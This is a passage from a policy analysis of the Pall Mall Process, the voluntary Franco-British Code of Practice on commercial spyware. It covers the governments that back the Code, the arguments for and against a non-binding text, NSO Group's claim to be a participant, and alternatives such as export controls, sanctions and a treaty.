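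Italy, Ireland and Luxembourg backed the Code at its launch, although Luxembourg is not listed on the Declaration. Italy is the only one of the three that Martin names as an endorser of the Industry Guidelines. If Ireland and Luxembourg are not among the other eight endorsers, the guidelines lack the support of two governments that are well placed to press companies to adopt them.

Other supporters matter because spyware was abused on their territory. Panagiotopoulos names Greece, Hungary and Poland. The Record described Hungary and Austria as surprising additions to the Code, because both had seen domestic spyware scandals and neither had joined the Declaration. Such governments may want to prevent another scandal, or they may want credit for backing a voluntary text that requires little of them. The list of supporters does not show which motive applies to any particular government.

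Greece shows how hard it is to judge what a government's support means. It is listed on the Declaration and backed the Code at its launch. By then it had one of Europe's best-documented spyware cases, the targeting of the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis with Predator. Predator's maker, Cytrox, was part of the Intellexa group of companies. In February 2026, ten months after Greece backed the Code, a Greek court convicted four people linked to Intellexa.

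The Code suggests criminal proceedings as one penalty, so the convictions are an example of what the supporting states said they wanted. But they are weak evidence that the Code works, because the case came to light before the Pall Mall Process began, and a prosecutor does not need a voluntary international text to enforce domestic criminal law. The convictions also concern people linked to the supplier, and do not establish who in the Greek state chose the targets or whether anyone independent reviewed that choice. The Code covers both the seller's conduct and the government's own use, and a government can find it much easier to act on the seller's conduct than on its own.

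### Reaching other regions

France and the UK are trying to widen the membership. Panagiotopoulos reports that by July 2026 they had held events in the Western Balkans, Southeast Asia and Latin America, and were planning a workshop for Africa that autumn. The Code has little or no support in these regions. Kosovo is its only backer in the Western Balkans, and Ghana is its only backer in Africa.

Some governments look easier to recruit than others. Malaysia and Singapore are already on the Declaration. Costa Rica and Lithuania are on neither the Declaration nor the Code, but they have joined the American-led statement on spyware, according to The Baltic Times.

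Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that a commitment from every EU member would send a strong signal. Of the eight missing members, Cyprus and Czechia have already backed the Declaration, and Lithuania has backed the American-led statement. If all eight joined, the rules would be more consistent across a single market where companies can easily move between countries. But the list would also become more European, and it would still not include Israel or India.

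## The case for a voluntary agreement and the objections to it

France and the UK are asking more governments to join a non-binding arrangement. France has defended the voluntary approach in some detail, but the UK has said much less about it than about why it wants to act.

### The French case

Rolland considers agreement on any common text, even a voluntary one, an important advance because hacking by police and intelligence services touches the core of state sovereignty. He thinks this is especially true when geopolitics is polarised and the international arrangements for strategic stability are breaking down. Judging by his argument, the hosts seem to have seen little chance of a binding text in 2025, though he does not say whether they sought one.

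He also defends the mixed format, in which diplomats, intelligence officers and human rights groups meet with companies that sell intrusion tools and companies that defend against them. He thinks this brings a wide range of expertise to the process and helps opposing camps understand one another's constraints. One participant in the Paris conference called the process an "accelerator" of discussion. Governments had to settle a national position within months, which in France required close consultation among several services. Diplomats now also discuss the subject at the United Nations.

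These are all effects on what governments talk about. Rolland offers no evidence that vendors had changed their behaviour, and three months after the Code it was too early to expect any. He accepts that carrying out the commitments matters more than agreeing to them.

In November 2026 the French foreign ministry argued that "a voluntary code is not, however, an optional code," because a government that gives its word before its peers, industries and citizens has made a commitment. According to Martin, the ministry also said that the Industry Guidelines add nothing to states' duties under international law and do not affect uses that governments regard as legitimate, such as protecting national security and fighting organised crime. That reassurance weakens the commitment, because if each state decides for itself which uses are legitimate, other governments have little basis for saying it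 has broken its word.

### The British case

In his speech at Lancaster House, Dowden said there was "no silver bullet" and that the pace of change demanded fast action. A voluntary text is quicker to agree than a treaty, but he did not make that argument. He wanted governments to use regulation, export controls and their position as customers, and he wanted vendors to vet and limit their own customers. He said participants would "ultimately" have to agree on an international framework, but did not say whether it should be binding.

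Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister in the Labour government that took office later that year, came closer to a justification. In *Second Pall Mall Process Conference in Paris, April 2025* (Doughty, 2025), he told delegates that the Code would help governments "regulate the market" and help legitimate companies by giving them a clear view of what counts as responsible. He added that governments had to put the measures into practice and hold themselves accountable, but did not say how.

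During the consultation on industry practice in late 2025, the NCSC explained that Britain does not want a ban because commercial intrusion tools are an essential part of many countries' work against serious crime and security threats. The aim, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*, is to "maximise the positive use" of the tools while trying to eradicate harmful use. A treaty could also permit lawful hacking, so this argument does not settle whether the rules should be voluntary or binding.

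Ministers seem to have told Parliament very little. When Doughty answered a question about the global response to cyber attacks in January 2026, he mentioned the Code in only one sentence, on the number of countries that had endorsed it, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber-attacks*. In 2021, before the process began, the government was asked whether it would follow the United States in blacklisting Pegasus. It replied that it had no American-style "entity list" for commerce, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Surveillance* (2021). In Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Surveillance* (2022), the government said that it was promoting tighter export controls with its partners, and that planting spyware on a computer without authority would probably be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

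### How a voluntary text could change the market

Both hosts rely on governments' influence in the market. In a joint statement on the Industry Guidelines, which Starks quotes, the two foreign ministries said they wanted to "disincentivise irresponsible activity", make the market more transparent and give businesses clarity.

Under a voluntary agreement, governments would agree on what responsible conduct looks like, then deny contracts and export licences to firms that fall short and penalise the worst of them. Firms that comply would win the business, so the rest would have to improve or lose it. Paulus adds that venture capital firms could use a code for companies when deciding what to fund. Governments would also put pressure on one another. She thinks a voluntary norm can become politically binding over time if the states that endorsed it come to expect one another to follow through.

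Katharina Sommer of NCC Group made a similar case when the Code came out, SecurityBrief Asia reported. She called it a huge step in the right direction that sets out the practice expected of states, even though it is not legally binding. Clear expectations suit her company, which tests its clients' security with their permission and has little to fear from the rules.

Spyware vendors have a less certain incentive to comply. A vendor gains only if the business it keeps in supporting states is worth more than the sales it loses by dropping customers and the cost of the required checks. A firm that sells mainly to European police forces has a strong reason to comply, but one whose best customers are governments with poor human rights records may not, particularly if its own government is outside the process.

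Nobody knows how many vendors are in each position. Korzak (2026) notes in *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware* that many vendors appear to be privately held and that even the industry's annual revenue is a matter of speculation. A leak from the Italian vendor Hacking Team showed more than €40 million in revenue from government contracts. This supports the idea that governments have influence as buyers, but only the governments that buy these tools have that influence.

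### A small group or a broad one

The process has far fewer members than some other cyber security initiatives. Doughty told Parliament in the same answer that 74 countries belonged to the Counter Ransomware Initiative. Paulus regards the small membership as an advantage. She told Panagiotopoulos that earlier cyber diplomacy efforts had involved many states and produced few results, whereas France and the UK had brought together a small group of like-minded states to address a narrow problem.

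Her argument also rests on her view in 2025 that the UN's working group on cyber security was unlikely to make substantial progress on commercial hacking tools, because Russia and China were in entrenched conflict with Western states. A smaller group could agree on a text and then bring it into UN discussions, as states had done with other initiatives.

A year earlier, Paulus had made the opposite criticism. In *The Pall Mall Process on Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, Herpig and Paulus (2024) wrote that the organisers seemed to have sacrificed substance to gain more supporters. Hungary, Mexico, Spain and Thailand had attended the Lancaster House conference but declined to be listed on the Declaration. Herpig and Paulus advised the hosts to work only with liberal democracies strongly committed to digital rights.

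The Code has a narrower group of backers than the Declaration and is much more detailed, which fits their advice. But the group is not as like-minded as Paulus's later account suggests. She lists Ghana, Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland among the supporters whose governments have abused spyware. A group limited to governments with no record of abuse could probably have agreed on stricter rules, but it would have left out some of the governments that most needed to change.

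### Governments as customers and makers

Herpig and Paulus objected mainly that the organisers had ignored the role of governments. By buying intrusion tools, governments create and maintain an industry that might not exist without them. The researchers also argued that governments very probably violate the UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities when they buy or build such tools. They wanted governments to develop their own tools and share them only with trustworthy partners or, if they could not, to vet their suppliers thoroughly.

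The Code addresses part of this objection because it covers governments as buyers, users and regulators. Paulus acknowledged this in 2025. But the Code still leaves out tools that governments make for themselves, and neither the UK nor France appears to have publicly explained why. Herpig and Paulus accepted that a narrower scope makes a process easier to start. Paulus has since proposed a separate code of conduct for government developers.

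Many smaller states lack the money or skilled people to build intrusion tools, as Korzak points out, so restrictions on the commercial trade affect them most. Building tools inside government also does not keep the skills there. Herpig and Paulus cite Project Raven, in which an American company sold intrusion capabilities to a hacking unit of the United Arab Emirates staffed by former employees of the US National Security Agency.

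### Whether "responsible use" makes spyware normal

Ní Aoláin objects to the premise of the process. In Just Security's *One Step Forward?*, she welcomed the Code's many references to human rights but worried about how readily states now accept spyware. Governments that used to be embarrassed when their use of it was exposed had endorsed a text that treats the tools as legitimate. She wrote that the language of "irresponsible use" comes from debates on arms control and new technology in which states were unwilling to accept binding rules, and that it risks legitimising tools that systematically violate rights. By 2026 her view had hardened, and she told Panagiotopoulos that the process had moved from "a denialism of use to an embrace of use" and encourages more use.

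She would first require vendors to design spyware so that it complies with human rights, and bar governments that cannot show independent judicial oversight from getting it. She thinks spyware should be a last resort even where the law allows it. She also objects that under the Code governments "may" apply principles such as necessity and proportionality, when they should have to. She offers NATO's 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence as a better model, which names six principles of responsible use, beginning with lawfulness.

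Paulus also worries that if more governments come to see buying these tools as acceptable, the market will grow and irresponsible vendors may benefit too.

The hosts do not deny that they accept the use of spyware. Their statements about legitimate uses imply that the tools are necessary and should be controlled. Ní Aoláin is right that this gives up on a ban. Her claim that the process encourages further use is harder to support, because many governments were buying spyware well before 2024 and nobody has shown that the Code led any of them to buy more. Openness also has a benefit, since a government that denies having spyware cannot publish rules for using it. Her criticism of the word "may" is stronger, because the drafters could have required these principles without deciding whether to ban spyware.

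### Accountability

Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that without a way to hold states to account, the Code "becomes a mere declaration of intent". She said it lacks one because many governments, particularly those with weaker militaries and intelligence agencies, regard commercial tools as important to their national security and are unlikely to submit to such a mechanism voluntarily. An international oversight mechanism for the market was among the proposals in the UK government's *Pall Mall Process Consultation Summary Report*, which came out before the Code.

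James Shires, the researcher who proposed the "permissioned" test, doubts that voluntary norms can work. He told The Record (*Pall Mall Process to tackle commercial hacking proliferation raises more concerns*) that states regularly flout the norms they have agreed at the UN. He contrasted such norms with targeted action against known abusers, whether states or companies.

The Industry Guidelines drew the same complaint. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre, which monitors companies' conduct, told Starks there was little evidence that spyware firms were meeting even their minimum responsibilities. She wants governments to set clear limits on use, attach binding conditions to their contracts, guarantee that victims are told, and move to "enforceable law". Access Now had also sought firmer duties, including the mandatory kill switches, but Natalia Krapiva said the group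 would keep working with the process.

The hosts answer with the French argument about giving one's word and Doughty's call for governments to hold themselves accountable. This kind of peer pressure can work only if governments know what their peers are doing, and the process has no system for tracking that. The hosts have promised to measure progress, so they accept at least part of the criticism.

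Britain and France have a mixed record themselves. In 2024, Just Security's *Seizing the Moment* found that neither country had taken concrete domestic measures against spyware, let alone measures close to those of the United States. Britain can impose asset freezes and travel bans on people and companies involved in cyber attacks, including those who give technical support. Freedom House's *Template for Submissions to the UK Government* (2025) argued that Britain had been slow to use these powers against spyware providers, in apparent conflict with the Code. A month later Britain did sanction I-SOON, a Chinese hacker-for-hire company, but such a company is an easier target than a spyware vendor whose customers include friendly governments.

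### Driving firms underground

Stricter rules might lead vendors to hide their business. Paulus describes a formal market, a black market and a grey area between them, and says the hosts are trying to bring more companies into the formal one. Fewer firms may comply if the rules are strict, but lenient rules will not change much. She also expects that pressure on spyware could push the people behind it towards hacking for hire or the exploit trade, which is one reason she favours the process's broad scope.

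As far as the record shows, the hosts have not directly answered this objection in public. The worry is reasonable, but the present market is not very open, so there may be less visibility to lose than the objection implies. The objection also applies more strongly to binding rules than to voluntary ones, so critics who want enforceable law have to deal with it too.

### NSO Group's claim to be a participant

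Because of the same worry, participants disagree about how to treat the worst vendors. Many want to include firms with a record of abuse in the hope that they will make real reforms, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. NSO Group's conduct soon illustrated the risk of including such firms.

In a "transparency report" published on 7 January 2026, the company presented its engagement with the Pall Mall Process as evidence of responsible governance. It described itself as a regulated firm with an established human rights programme and a practical perspective to contribute. Unlike earlier editions, the report omitted the number of customers the company had turned away or dropped because of abuse.

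French and British officials said they had not invited NSO to participate. A British official said that a submission to the consultation did not count as participation in the process or as compliance, and did not imply that a company was considered responsible. The UK government had published a similar disclaimer when it opened the consultation. A French official pointed to an ongoing judicial investigation in France into abuses of Pegasus and called the facts "extremely serious".

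Civil society groups wanted more than a disclaimer. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab asked the organisers to disqualify NSO for "process abuse", arguing that an open consultation lets any company present a few emails as proof of good governance. Amnesty International's Elina Castillo Jiménez wanted companies with such records kept out until they showed a commitment to reform. Krapiva disputed NSO's claim that it was subject to strict export licensing, since Israel had approved sales to Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and Rwanda, among others. Rand Hammoud, also of Access Now, asked for clear criteria for engaging with industry.

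The diplomats' assurance in July that the process would not consult sanctioned companies met part of these demands.

The episode gives the hosts' theory some support. NSO evidently thought an association with the process was worth advertising, so a reputation for responsibility has commercial value. But the company tried to claim that reputation without changing anything, and officials issued their denials only after journalists asked. The Industry Guidelines could invite similar claims, because a vendor can say it follows them and buyers will have to check whether that is true.

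### The hosts' own industries

Shires also told The Record that some developing states find it "ironic" that the UK and France want to restrict access to hacking tools while championing their own spyware industries. Korzak expects this division between "have" and "have not" states to complicate any attempt to limit the trade. The Code's definition of proliferation adds to the problem because it excludes licensed sales by French or British firms.

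A disclosure in July 2026 strengthened the complaint. The journalism consortium Forbidden Stories found that France had briefly explored buying Pegasus and that Macron rejected the purchase in 2020 to avoid relying on foreign technology, according to allAfrica's *France-Morocco Rapprochement Overshadowed By Fresh Pegasus Spying Claims* (2026). The reported reason had nothing to do with the abuses linked to Pegasus. This is consistent with France's stated view that states may legitimately use such tools, and also with the suspicion that countries able to build their own find it easier to be strict about the trade.

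The same investigation showed why France might want restrictions for its own protection. It reported forensic evidence of Pegasus on the phones of seven French ministers, including Sébastien Lecornu, who was prime minister when the findings came out. It attributed the spying to Morocco, which denies the accusation and has demanded evidence.

Neither host seems to have replied publicly to the charge of double standards. Shires gave no examples of the industries he had in mind, and France's interest in Pegasus came four years before the process began. Both governments could answer the charge more easily if they published what they buy and which exports they license. The Code only encourages states to explore doing so.

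### Export law, sanctions, a moratorium or a treaty

Voluntary and binding rules are less opposed than the debate suggests, because the voluntary Code encourages governments to use binding instruments of their own, including export controls, limits on public procurement, financial sanctions, travel bans and prosecution.

Export law has the longest history. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, added spyware technologies to its lists. The arrangement is not a treaty, and its members apply the lists through national law, so it is a useful precedent for the Code. These laws can be effective. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four people responsible for the FinFisher spyware group with illegally selling to the Turkish government, and the company had already become insolvent after investigators seized its bank accounts.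 But other vendors took its place, as Korzak notes happened with early spyware firms in general.

The United States has gone furthest with sanctions. It put NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, on its trade blacklist in 2021. In March 2024 it froze the American assets of two people and five entities linked to Intellexa, and a month later it imposed visa restrictions on 13 people who were involved in the trade or were close relatives of those involved. An earlier executive order barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed security risks or that foreign governments had misused. These measures reached named targets faster than a code could, but they depended on one government's willingness to act. The Code's supporters agree to explore coordinating such measures, which could make them harder to evade.

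Victims and technology companies can also sue. In May 2025, an American court ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp almost $170 million in punitive damages, which the court later cut to $4 million.

The Code is not a treaty and does not include a moratorium. In 2021, dozens of civil society groups and experts called for an immediate halt to the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology, and Costa Rica's government has called for a moratorium on spyware. Korzak thinks that accepting that these tools have legitimate uses effectively rules out a straightforward ban.

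A treaty could allow those uses and still bind its members. At an informal meeting of UN Security Council members in January 2025, Pakistan called for a legal framework on commercial spyware, according to APP's *At UN, Pakistan urges legal framework to address misuse of spyware*. Ní Aoláin argues that binding standards have worked better than voluntary codes in arms control, but names no treaty as an example. Korzak considers regulating the trade internationally, as governments do with aviation or pharmaceuticals, but thinks the prospects are slim in the current geopolitical climate. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Israel, which decides where NSO may sell Pegasus, has not joined even the voluntary process.
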